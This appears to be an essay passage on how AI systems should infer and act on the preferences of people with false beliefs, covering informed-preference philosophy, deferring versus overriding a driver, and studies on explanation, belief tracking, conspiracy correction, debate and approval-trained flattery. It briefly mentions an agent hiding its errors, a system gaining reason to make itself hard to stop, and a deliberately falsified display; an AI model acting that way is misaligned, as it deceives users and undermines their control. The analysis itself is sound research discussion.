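If the diamond is worth 10 points to Fred and he is 70% sure that it is in box A rather than box B, he values choosing A at 7 points and choosing B at 3. If he knew that it was in B, he would value choosing A at 0 and choosing B at 10. This applies the counterfactual test for false beliefs to the value of an act instead of to a signal. It works only if the person's utility function u already assigns values to the outcomes that are actually possible and does not change when the person learns the truth.

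Someone also has to decide how many facts to supply. Williams thinks that an unknown fact gives a person a reason only if it is fairly close and immediate. Otherwise we would say only that the person would have a reason if they knew it. Yudkowsky has a similar measure, which he calls distance. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance, their present self would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of study to answer, and his code might depend on how his education went.

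### Supplying all the facts

Some philosophers define a person's good as what she would want if she knew everything relevant. These full-information accounts try to explain her good in terms of her wants, while allowing that her actual wants can be a poor guide. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Full-information accounts correct for her ignorance but still tie her good to what she would want. If her good had nothing to do with her wants, as Loeb (1995) points out in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it.

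In Richard Brandt's version, "good" means what it is rational to desire, which is what someone would desire after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of available information that would have a specific effect on their desires. Available information includes only the accepted science of the day, what publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic.

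Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) developed another version, in which an informed, clear-thinking counterpart of the person, A+, considers the situation of the actual person, A. According to Metapsychology's review of Railton's book *Facts, Values, and Norms*, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want. This can differ from what A+ wants for itself. A skier who knew where the snow was unstable might ski alone, but would want the actual skier, who doesn't know, to hire a guide. In the earlier lunch example, the woman was 90% sure that the noodle shop was open. Her informed self knows that it has closed and would gain nothing by phoning, but would want her to phone rather than walk there and miss lunch. A machine that gave people whatever their informed selves would choose for themselves would assign no value to hiring a guide or phoning the shop.

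In one of Railton's examples, Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller, is choosing between milk and water. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) explains that, whatever Lonnie believes, water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse, and that he can learn this from experience. Metapsychology stresses that facts about the actual person determine what A+ would want for A. For Lonnie, these facts include how his body responds to milk. Someone who knows such facts can often work out what A+ would want without imagining A+ in detail.

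Yudkowsky, who wanted a goal for a superintelligent machine, changes more about the person than Brandt or Railton do. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is for the machine to act where people's wishes would agree "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It also takes into account how people would develop together. Only the part about knowing more is informed preference. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a simpler way after another week's thought.

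A person's motives change as they become more like the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Many people would agree, but this reasoning relies on a judgement about which of Fred's motives represent him, whereas learning the contents of a box required no such judgement.

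### Whether the informed self has one answer

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is "unworkable". *Against utilitarianism*, by the writer Gwern, reconstructs the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. To judge which of several possible lives is best for a person, the informed self must know what each would be like.
2. Living a life can reveal things that no description conveys, so the informed self has to live each one.
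3. If the informed self lives them one after another and remembers them all, the memories change the later lives.
4. If the informed self forgets each life before starting the next and recovers the memories at the end, the judgements made during different lives may conflict.
5. The informed self therefore has no single vantage point from which to rank the lives.

Someone who has lived their whole life in one village may enjoy it partly because they know nothing else. An informed version of them who remembers ten years in a city can't find out what that enjoyment is like. The order of experiences also matters, since the village may seem dull after the city and the city may seem lonely after the village.

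Gwern replies that the argument requires an informed self who never makes a mistake, and that no system of ethics could meet this demand. *Against utilitarianism* also reports two replies from graduate theses. Stephen Campbell would compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise, just as people accept rough comparisons between flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa rejects the second premise because he thinks factual knowledge about a life is enough to assess it. A reader commenting on the same page suggests accepting that some lives can't be ranked, much as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

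These replies make Sobel's conclusion look too strong, but Campbell and the commenter concede that informed preferences between whole lives may be rough or may not exist. The driver's choice avoids this difficulty because he already knows what ten and thirty minutes in a car are like, and the only fact he lacks is the closure rate.

Brandt's requirement that people picture facts vividly creates a similar difficulty, because a fact can be made vivid in more than one way. The driver could read that the bridge is open on 19 days out of 20, or watch a film of someone stuck there for 100 minutes on one of the other days. Neither would misinform him, but he might choose the bridge after reading the figure and the valley after watching the film. One response is to count a preference as informed only if it stays the same across different fair presentations and different orders of learning. Yudkowsky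 uses the term "spread" for cases where the extrapolation gives unpredictable or random results. If the spread is large, a machine has no basis for treating any one result as the person's real wish.

Sometimes more facts would not help. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone deciding whether to marry. If they marry, they will become perfectionist about marriage and find their own disappointing. If they stay single, they will have less exacting standards and wish they were married. Knowing this does not tell them which standards to use. By Yudkowsky's regret test, both choices are mistakes. The paper also considers the reverse case, in which the person will prefer whichever life they choose, so both choices pass the test. In Fred's case, regret, satisfaction and informed choice all favored box B, but they can disagree when the decision itself changes what someone wants.

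### Advice from a stranger

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises the different objection that the informed self may be too unlike the actual person to speak for them. She starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Supporters of full-information accounts can hardly reject this idea, since it is much of their accounts' appeal. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* also takes the intuition behind desire-based accounts to be that the goals used to judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it.

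Rosati's next premise is that a person may lack the emotional capacities needed to fully understand her options. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. To grasp how this makes them feel, her informed self would need to empathise with them. The actual woman may lack this empathy, and so may not care what her informed self wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to.

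Rosati also argues that we cannot coherently imagine a fully informed adviser. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach does not change a person's tastes, but someone deciding whether to spend their life caring about other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is choosing what kind of person to be. Each life can be fully appreciated only by a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

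Norlin replies that Rosati shows the adviser to be puzzling but not impossible, and that whether real people would care about its advice is an empirical question. He also points out that her arguments apply only if the adviser knows everything. She might accept an account that supplied only what the actual person is capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) likewise suggests that a weaker information requirement might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms, although he prefers to do without an informed self.

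Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with their current motives, and so deal poorly with questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are part of their motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, the empathetic adviser appeals to something she cares about, but if she has no such wish, Beaulieu's reply gives her no reason to listen.

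*Against utilitarianism* quotes a further challenge from David Enoch. We check a watch's batteries because the real time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and we would have no such reason to check the batteries. Enoch argues that, similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it is unclear why the desires they would have if better informed should have more authority than the ones they actually have.

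This is a serious problem for a theory of what makes things good, but it also shows why the petrol and diamond cases are easy. Fred already wants the diamond, and his false belief about the boxes makes his request for box A a bad guide to that desire. The same applies to the driver. Reward learning can therefore use informed preferences to handle many everyday mistakes without settling whether a fully informed self is possible. This justification fails when the facts would change the goal itself, because the person then has no settled goal for the request to reflect.

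### Caring about something that does not exist

Even a fixed goal can cause trouble if it refers to something that exists only in the person's picture of the world. People mostly care about things they infer and can't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. They also want the friend to be happy, not just to look happy. Let X stand for everything in a woman's picture of the world, including what she infers. She chooses the action a with the highest value of

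E[u(X) | a]

where the average uses her own beliefs. A helper should try to raise u itself. Raising only her estimate of u could mean fooling her, as the CUDA agent did when it hid its errors. But u is a function of the things in her picture. A machine with a different picture has to work out what each of them corresponds to, if anything. Alignment researchers call this the pointers problem.

If the machine uses the person's own model of the world, it inherits her mistakes, but a better model may leave out some things she cares about. The driver's case avoids this problem because his model and the navigation system's both contain roads, closures and travel times, and differ only in a probability. Depression is harder because a patient may think of it as one hidden condition that causes all his symptoms, while a machine may model only the symptoms and how they reinforce one another. The machine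 then has no variable called "depression" to reduce, and it could fail him by merely persuading him that he was cured.

One approach is to ask what the patient would accept as a better way of tracking what he cares about. He may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed he is more than his own, even though she describes depression in terms he would not use. He could come to trust a machine in the same way. By this standard, his own view of what counts as good evidence determines whether the machine's model is better than his.

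This approach works less well if the thing does not exist at all. Suppose a woman wants her ancestors' ghosts to be happy. If ghosts play a small part in her life, the discovery that there are none may change little. But suppose she explains honesty, hard work and the duty not to harm her family in terms of what the ghosts want. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might react in several ways:

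- She might conclude that these duties never had any basis, and abandon them.
- She might keep the duties and base them on what she owes the living.
- She might keep the rituals too, out of respect for her family's customs.
- She might not know what to think, and might distrust her own first reaction.

A machine that knew her well might correctly predict her first reaction, but that would not establish her informed preference, because she may want time, or someone wiser to talk to, before she decides what to value. Under Williams's rule, her wish to please the ghosts gives her no reason to act, but the rule does not determine what should replace that wish. In the formula for informed value, p* gives no weight to states of the world with ghosts, and she has never decided what u should be in the remaining states.

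Few people's values depend so completely on one belief. The woman probably loves her family for reasons that have nothing to do with ghosts, and a machine could safely act on that. Even her rituals may have several motives, since someone who lights incense for the dead may also do it because the neighbours do, or because they like the smell. Williams also notes that people can gain and lose desires by deliberating or by imagining more fully what something would be like, so a change of values after learning a fact can be reasonable. But it is hard to predict the change well enough to act on it before the person has made it.

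In a more optimistic example from Yudkowsky, Fred hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who will not hate anyone. Such beings are a myth, but Yudkowsky imagines that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he found this out. In the story, the machine can check this by looking inside Fred's mind. Without that ability, it might only be guessing which parts of a person's ideal would survive the loss of the belief behind it.

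### Who decides what is false

Yudkowsky invented the celestial beings, so he can stipulate that they are a myth, but the designer of a real system has to choose a source for p*, the corrected belief. Brandt used the science of the day and publicly accessible evidence. Using these sources lets other people check what the system treats as true. Loeb objected that, on Brandt's view, what is good for a person would change implausibly with the state of science. This is less of a problem for a machine, which has to work from some body of evidence, as long as it can revise its judgement when the evidence changes.

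Calling a belief false is easiest to justify when people can check the facts for themselves. The drinker can smell the bottle, Fred can look in the boxes, and the driver can read a record of closures. A record can be out of date, so the system should still treat its own figure as evidence that could be wrong. But everyone can agree on what would settle the question, and once it is settled, what the informed person would want is usually clear.

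When an empirical claim is contested, experts may agree that a person's belief is wrong without agreeing on the right answer. Suppose a patient is considering a treatment with side effects worth −2 points to her and a benefit worth 10 points if it works. The treatment is worth taking if its chance of success is above 20%. She thinks the chance is 90%.

| Experts' estimates of success | Informed value of the treatment | What she would choose if informed |
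|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | +1 to +4 | The treatment |
| 10% to 40% | −1 to +2 | It depends on the expert |
| 5% to 15% | −1.5 to −0.5 | No treatment |

She is overconfident by every expert's estimate in the table. In the first row, her mistake doesn't change the choice. In the second, a machine can determine that she is too confident, but it can't reliably determine which option she would want if she knew the truth, because nobody knows the truth well enough. If the designer picked one expert's figure, the machine would give a definite answer, but that answer would depend on which expert the designer chose.

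Moral disagreements pose a different problem, because the person may not be missing any fact. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. If he is right about what the army is like, and careful thought about what he already cares about wouldn't lead him to enlist, then enlisting is not his informed preference. His family may still believe he has a duty to enlist. Williams doubts that anyone has reasons to act that are independent of their own motives, though other philosophers disagree. Either way, a system that claimed Owen would want to enlist "if he knew the facts" would be presenting his family's values as information he lacked.

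Religious beliefs often combine claims that someone could test with claims that nobody knows how to test. A believer may treasure a piece of cloth because they think a saint once wore it, and a laboratory may show that the cloth is too recent. Accepting the result would correct that belief, but the believer might still treasure the cloth because generations of people have prayed over it. No laboratory can settle whether the saint hears those prayers. A designer who set p* for that question would be deciding that many users were mistaken, whatever probability the designer chose. The woman in the earlier example, who objected to diverting a river because her ancestors live in it, also combined the two kinds of claim.

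Yudkowsky suggests that if a person's volition is too unpredictable or contradictory, his proposed machine should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely. He also wants it to be more certain before doing something people can't understand than before preventing something they would regret. For example, he imagines an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could grasp. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying it.

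Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for people helping one another. He thinks they should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too inclined to interfere for someone else's good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky does not think this rule is enough for a very powerful machine, which might explain that a wish is deadly and then grant it anyway. But an engineer who followed the rule with the woman at the river would tell her whether the diversion would flood a burial ground, as she feared. If she still objected, he could not claim that she secretly agreed with him.

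## Telling, showing or acting for a mistaken person

An engineer who tells the woman at the river whether a diversion would flood the burial ground may change what she believes, but inferring what she wants would not. The sixth premise, that a machine leaves the person mistaken even when it finds the right objective, is correct as a claim about inference.

What the machine does next may still correct the person. If the navigation system takes the bridge and the driver sees that it is open, he has new evidence, even if nobody planned to give it to him. A system with a belief model can also inform him on purpose, because it can represent a driver who would choose differently if he knew more. An uncertainty-only system sees no value in informing him, so it can correct him only by accident. Deliberate correction has five requirements:

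| Requirement | In the driver's case | The risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| A belief model | The system represents his 35% estimate separately from his wish for speed | It has no reason to tell him anything |
| Better-grounded knowledge of the fact | It has closure records, while he has a few memories | It may replace his error with its own |
| A judgement that the error matters | The error costs him about 15 minutes a trip | It interrupts him about trivia |
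| An action that can change the belief | It can show him the records or the bridge | It can only obey him or overrule him |
| A person able to check | He can look at the evidence himself | He has to take its word, true or false |

### The driver's options in minutes

In the constructed example, the bridge road takes 15 minutes on average and the valley road takes 30. Suppose the system has a belief model and is nearly certain that the driver wants speed and overestimates closures. He asks for the valley road.

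The system can defer to him, or it can override him by acting on his informed preference without his consent. Suppose that if it silently heads for the bridge, he turns back 80% of the time, and each of those trips takes 35 minutes in total. The system can also spend a minute telling him the closure rate and then take the road he chooses. Let q be the probability that he believes the system. If the bridge has a camera, the system could instead spend the minute showing him a live picture.

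| Response | Calculation | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Defer and take the valley road | | 30 |
| Silently take the bridge | 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 15 | 31 |
| Tell him the closure rate, then follow his choice | 1 + 15q + 30(1 − q) | 31 − 15q |
| Show him the bridge, then follow his choice | 1 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 | 12 |

Deferring takes 30 minutes whether or not the system is right about the bridge. This makes it a safe choice for a system that might be wrong, although it wastes 15 minutes whenever the system is right.

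If the system overrides the driver and he turns back with probability t, the average trip takes 15 + 20t minutes, so overriding is faster on average than deferring when t is below 75%. If he couldn't turn back, the trip would take 15 minutes, which is less than telling him takes even if he is certain to believe it. A system that counted only minutes would therefore have a reason to make itself hard to stop. Counting only minutes leaves out the driver's interest in deciding where his own car goes. It also leaves out later trips, when a driver who has caught the system ignoring him may be less willing to believe what it tells him.

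Telling him is better than deferring if q exceeds 1/15, or about 7%, so a one-minute explanation is worthwhile even if he would ignore it nine times out of ten. If he keeps believing it, the explanation also covers later trips, and over 20 trips q only has to exceed 1/300. He doesn't have to accept the exact figure, because the bridge looks better to him at any estimate below 20%.

But q measures his trust and not the system's accuracy. If the bridge is really closed on more than 20% of days, it takes longer than the valley road on average, and the driver's choice was right all along. Suppose the system's 5% is correct with probability p, and otherwise his 35% is correct, which would make the bridge road average 45 minutes. If he is equally likely to believe the system in both cases, telling him takes

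31 − 15q · (2p − 1) minutes

Telling him is worthwhile if q exceeds 1/12 when p = 90%, or 1/3 when p = 60%. When p is below 50%, making the system more persuasive lengthens his average trip.

This is why the person has to be able to check what the system tells him. Suppose p is 60% and the driver believes the system 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Telling him then takes 28.6 minutes on average. If he can look up the records, and therefore believes a wrong figure only 10% of the time, the average falls to 24.4 minutes, although the system is no more accurate.

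The live picture works even better because he doesn't have to accept any claim about the closure rate. He takes the bridge if the picture shows it open and the valley road otherwise. This takes 12 minutes by the system's figures and 18 by his own, so he would agree to look even while he still believed the bridge was often closed. But this approach requires a camera and a driver who trusts the picture.

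### Why experience may not be enough

The driver's false belief keeps him away from the evidence of his mistake, so he is unlikely to discover it without help, even though he makes the trip every day.

Suppose he holds his estimate as firmly as if he had seen the bridge closed on 7 days out of 20. Each time he crosses and finds it open, he adds one day to the total, so he needs 15 open crossings in a row to bring his estimate down to 7/35, or 20%. If he follows the Boltzmann formula, he crosses about once in eight trips at first and more often as his estimate falls, so the 15 crossings would take about 58 trips on average. If he found the bridge closed once along the way, he would need 20 crossings in total.

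He crosses only because the formula makes him occasionally choose the road he thinks is worse. A driver who always took the road that looked better would never cross, and his estimate would stay at 35%. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because someone who underestimates closures keeps driving to the bridge and finding it closed. Experience alone therefore leaves people with too many exaggerated fears. If the driver looked at the camera before every trip, he would also get evidence on the days he stays away, and his estimate would fall to 20% after about 20 looks.

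A cautious person can also block the action that would show a machine's plan was safe. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that even watching a successful attempt would always help. They cite research on risk suggesting that beliefs often resist contrary evidence, and people can explain away a surprising result. For example, the driver might attribute the bridge being open to good weather. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether watching a system act corrects misconceptions.

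### The smallest explanation that is enough

If the system decides to tell someone something, it has to choose what to say. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat this as a search problem. Their robot has a plan that is the cheapest possible given what it knows, but the plan looks wasteful or wrong to a person with a different picture of the task. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's picture. It is complete if the robot's plan is the cheapest one in the changed picture too:

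C(plan, changed picture) = lowest cost of any plan in the changed picture

where C is the cost of the plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still uses this definition, under the name "model reconciliation".

In the example, a robot called Fetch has to move a block to another room. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up the block, drive and put it down, and sees no point in tucking the arm. Telling the person that driving requires a tucked arm is enough. This is a minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that makes the robot's plan look best to the person.

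The algorithm starts from the person's model and tries single changes, then combinations of changes, until the plan is optimal in the changed model. Every change has to agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the algorithm on standard planning puzzles after deleting random facts from a simulated person's model. In two of the three kinds of puzzle, the person was missing ten facts, and explanations of one to three facts were enough. In the third, the person was missing five facts and needed four or all five. The search takes much longer when the two models differ more. On one puzzle, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

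A short explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. Suppose the person later finds out that Fetch must also lower its torso before driving, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm does this. The plan now seems to be missing a step. The robot could have prevented this by explaining from the start that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. With these two facts, the plan still makes sense whatever the person learns about the remaining differences between their beliefs and the robot's.

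A minimal explanation can fail the driver in a similar way. To choose the bridge, he only needs to hear that it is closed on fewer than one day in five. Suppose he settles on 19%, which gives him an average of 29 minutes for the bridge. If he then learns that a closure delays him by 110 minutes rather than 100, his estimate rises to about 31 minutes and he goes back to the valley, although the bridge's real average is only 15.5. Telling him the actual closure rate would have prevented this and takes no longer. There may also be more than one shortest explanation, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

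The method assumes that the robot already knows how the person understands the task and that the person can plan as well as the robot can. It also treats the robot's model as correct, so a robot with a wrong map would pass its error on to the person when explaining its plan. Chakraborti and colleagues note that if explanations did not have to agree with the robot's model, the same search could find ones that the robot "knows are not true".

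Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea on people in a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside has an old map that doesn't show which routes are now blocked by rubble or newly open. In the first study, participants played the robot and marked changes on the commander's map to justify a route. Most marked every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked another group to use as little information as possible, most of their explanations were minimally complete. Some participants also compared how long different routes were, which the algorithm doesn't do. A similar explanation to the driver would include "15 minutes against 30" as well as the closure rate.

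In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned points for correct judgements and lost points for wrong ones, with a small penalty for each explanation they requested. People who asked for explanations usually judged the routes correctly, and most participants agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

These participants had good reason to believe the robot. Its plans were all workable, its explanations were true, and the researchers had told the participants that their maps might be out of date. The study shows that people can use a correction once they accept it, but not whether someone as confident as the driver would accept one, or whether the extra trust would protect or harm people when the robot was wrong.

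The study also measured what a robot gives up by behaving as the person expects. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 facts. Plans that looked best on the commander's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. Like deferring to the driver, doing what the person expects avoids an explanation but means following a worse plan on every trip. Even when the robot did what was expected, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

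### Changing what the person sees

Some mistakes come from how people read the evidence, and telling them the facts would not help for long. A pilot who misjudges a dial will misjudge it again a second later. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, leave the person's way of reading evidence alone and change the evidence. Their assistant works out the state of the world from the real observations. It then predicts what the user would believe after seeing each possible display, and shows the one that minimises

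D(assistant's belief ‖ user's predicted belief)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between probability distributions used earlier.

The assistant can help without knowing the user's current goal, because an accurate view of the situation helps with most goals. But it needs a model of how the user forms beliefs. To learn one, it watches the user perform practice tasks, asks afterwards what the goal was, and looks for beliefs that would make the user's actions sensible. The same three researchers used a similar method in 2018, but that system didn't try to change players' beliefs, while this one tries to make them accurate.

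Twelve people tried the assistant on four tasks. In a driving game with a delayed video feed, the assistant replaced old frames with its prediction of the present scene, and users stayed on the road more. In an image-recognition task, it revealed the most informative rows of a handwritten digit first. In a navigation task, users had to find their way on a small grid from mentions of nearby objects, some of which the researchers had left off the users' maps. The assistant learned to mention other objects instead of the missing ones, and users reached their goals faster.

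The fourth task was a version of Lunar Lander in which players tended to land at an unsafe angle. The assistant could change only a small tilt indicator on the screen. It learned that players underestimated the tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt on the indicator by an amount fitted to each player. Players then kept the craft more level (p < 0.05). The assisted rounds always came second in this task, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though the researchers point to a sharp jump when the assistance began. They measured the accuracy of beliefs directly only with simulated users, and inferred from real players' better performance that their beliefs had become more accurate.

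An exaggerated tilt indicator gives a false reading so that the player ends up with a true belief. The method works as long as players keep misreading the indicator in the same way and the assistant is more accurate than the player. Reddy and colleagues expect that players who adapt will usually do better still. But a player who learned to read the indicator correctly without knowing it was exaggerated would start to overcorrect.

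The same approach would be harder to defend with the driver. Suppose again that he moves only halfway to whatever figure the system gives him, so the true figure leaves him at 20% and indifferent between the roads. If the system claims that the bridge never closes, he ends up at 17.5%, which is closer to the truth, and takes the bridge. But the lie would stop working the first time he found the bridge closed, and he would then have good reason to distrust the system's next figure. The driver also thinks he is hearing a fact, unlike a player who agrees to use an adjusted display.

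### Robots that notice false beliefs

In these experiments, someone had already decided that the user needed help. A household robot would have to notice a false belief for itself and judge whether it was worth mentioning. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) deals with noticing the belief. In its main test, a simulated person leaves a tidy house and returns to find that most things have moved. A robot follows the person from room to room, keeping one map of where things are and another of where the person thinks they are.

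The robot updates the second map by working out what the person could have seen. It estimates the person's position and direction of gaze, and fills in a likely path when the person was out of view. If the person has not looked into the bedroom since coming home, the robot assumes that they still picture it as it was. On average, the robot's estimate of where the person thought each object was had an error of about 36 centimetres, and the simulator's own errors accounted for more than a third of this.

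What someone has had the chance to see is evidence only about their beliefs, unlike the driver's valley trips, which also reflect his preferences. If the navigation system's records showed that his last few crossings had all been during a month of repairs, there would be good reason to doubt his estimate of closures before the system interpreted a single valley trip.

The robot then chose which mistakes to mention. For nine activities, such as cooking a meal or brushing teeth, a language model had to pick out the misplaced objects that the person would need. With the instructions that Kolb and colleagues preferred, 77% of the objects it picked were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant ones. With other instructions, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of those it picked were relevant. Kolb and colleagues preferred the more selective version because they expect people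 to mind a missing suggestion less than a wrong one. This seems right for a misplaced spoon, but for a danger such as a gas leak, the robot should risk a wrong warning rather than a missed one.

Kolb and colleagues assume that a person notices everything in view, although people often overlook things in plain sight. They also track the errors in the robot's own map, because a robot with a bad map may misinform people. They ran the system on a real robot as well, but took their measurements in simulation.

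In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) study when a robot should step in. They test this in simulated homes, where the robot watches what happens and is supposed to help only when a false belief or an unstated goal gets in someone's way. In one scenario, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing while his mistake is harmless, but when he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot gets it from the refrigerator and hands it to him.

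The MindClaw system keeps a two-part table of where objects are and where each person believes they are. At each step, a separate component decides whether to update the table, reason about the person, act or do nothing. MindClaw intervened at the right time in about 36% of the episodes that called for help, and it did not intervene in 99.9% of those that didn't. It completed the task in only 14% of episodes. GPT-5.4, the best of the general-purpose models on that measure, completed 4%, and several others completed none. Some models got near-perfect scores for not intervening because they almost never did anything.

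When the researchers removed the belief table, MindClaw's task completion fell from 14% to zero. This is direct evidence that a separate record of beliefs is useful for deciding when to help, though it comes from one system in simulated homes. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of task "false-belief correction", but their scores measure timing and actions, not what the person believes afterwards. If David gets his apple without seeing where it came from, he may look in the wrong place again tomorrow.

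### Changing minds by conversation

The driver could check a closure rate in a minute, but many false beliefs are more entangled with a person's other opinions. In experiments published in 2024, conversations with an AI system reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories they believed. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Conspiracy theories are a hard test because psychologists have often assumed that evidence does little against the most stubborn false beliefs.

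In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested possible causes by removing them one at a time. American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI system summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4 in the first experiment or GPT-5.2 in the second, and rated the statement again. The analysis covered 2,193 people whose first rating was 50 or above. The table shows how far average confidence fell.

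| What the AI did | Experiment | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Argued against the belief with evidence | 1 | 10.9 |
| The same, with instructions to inform and not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| The same, after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 |
| The same, presented as a debate with the participant | 1 | 11.9 |
| The same, in about half as many words | 1 | 13.8 |
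| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Argued against the belief with evidence | 2 | 14.6 |
| Sent one tailored message with no conversation | 2 | 11.8 |
| Talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs | 2 | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. In the second experiment, compared with the unrelated chat, the full conversation had an effect of 0.88 standard deviations and the single message had an effect of 0.69. To change people's minds, a machine therefore mainly needs relevant facts that answer their own reasons, and it doesn't have to hide its purpose or befriend them. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence. However, the comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so smaller effects of tone or framing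 may have gone unnoticed.

Trust in AI made only a modest difference. Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment with the two from 2024 and found that each extra point of trust, on a seven-point scale, went with a reduction in confidence about two points larger. Even people with fairly low trust, one standard deviation below the average, lowered their confidence by 10.7 points more than people who had an unrelated chat. The effect was also smaller among people who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak.

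Most people still believed their theory afterwards. Of those who began above 50 in the second experiment, 23% ended below 50 after the full conversation and 17% after the single message, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated chat. As a rough illustration, if the driver were as hard to convince as the people who got the single message, telling him would take 31 − 15 × 0.17, or about 28.5 minutes, which is still less time than deferring. In the version without evidence, only 6% ended below 50, and at that rate telling him would take slightly longer than deferring.

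The main outcome in both experiments was a rating people gave right after the conversation, so these results can't show how long the change lasts. That matters for the driver, who would have to be told again every morning if he forgot. The experiments also tested only attempts to lower belief. They show that good evidence can move people towards the truth, but a system that sincerely relied on bad evidence might move them away from it.

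### Arguing both sides

A listener with a single adviser depends on that adviser being right. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to give each side a reason to expose the other's errors, so a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it when someone points it out. In the driver's case, one system could argue for 5% and the other for 35%. If the first had used records that left out the winter, the second would have a reason to mention it. Debate would help if it made the driver less likely to accept a wrong figure without making him much less likely to accept a right one.

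Judges who start out mistaken are the important case, because a debate that only convinces people who already agree corrects nobody. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with strong and differing beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to assess claims from a set of 121 that are hard for non-experts to judge and that experts had checked against scientific papers. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge, and concluded that debate helps. Since the claims had known answers, the study could measure whether judges became more accurate, not just whether they changed their minds. Accuracy is a better test of correction than a fall in confidence, because people can also lose confidence in a true belief.

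*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a contrast that affects whether researchers can use language models in place of mistaken human judges, which would be faster and cheaper than running experiments with people. The researchers gave each AI judge a prior belief and told it to respond from that perspective, rely only on that belief and the debate, and change its view if the arguments were strong enough. The weaker models' failure to correct themselves may partly reflect these instructions, since a model playing someone with a fixed opinion may stay in character. A developer who tested debates on such judges could wrongly conclude that debate doesn't correct mistaken people.

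## Correction, flattery and manipulation

Telling the driver how rarely the bridge closes saves him time on average, but a system trained on his approval may learn not to tell him, because someone who is sure of a false belief sees a correction as a mistake.

In a constructed case, the driver says that the bridge is often closed, asks which road to take, and rates the reply out of 10. He gives 8 to a reply that agrees with him, 9 to a correction that convinces him, and 3 to a correction that doesn't. Suppose a correction convinces him 17% of the time, the same rate as the single tailored message in the conspiracy experiments.

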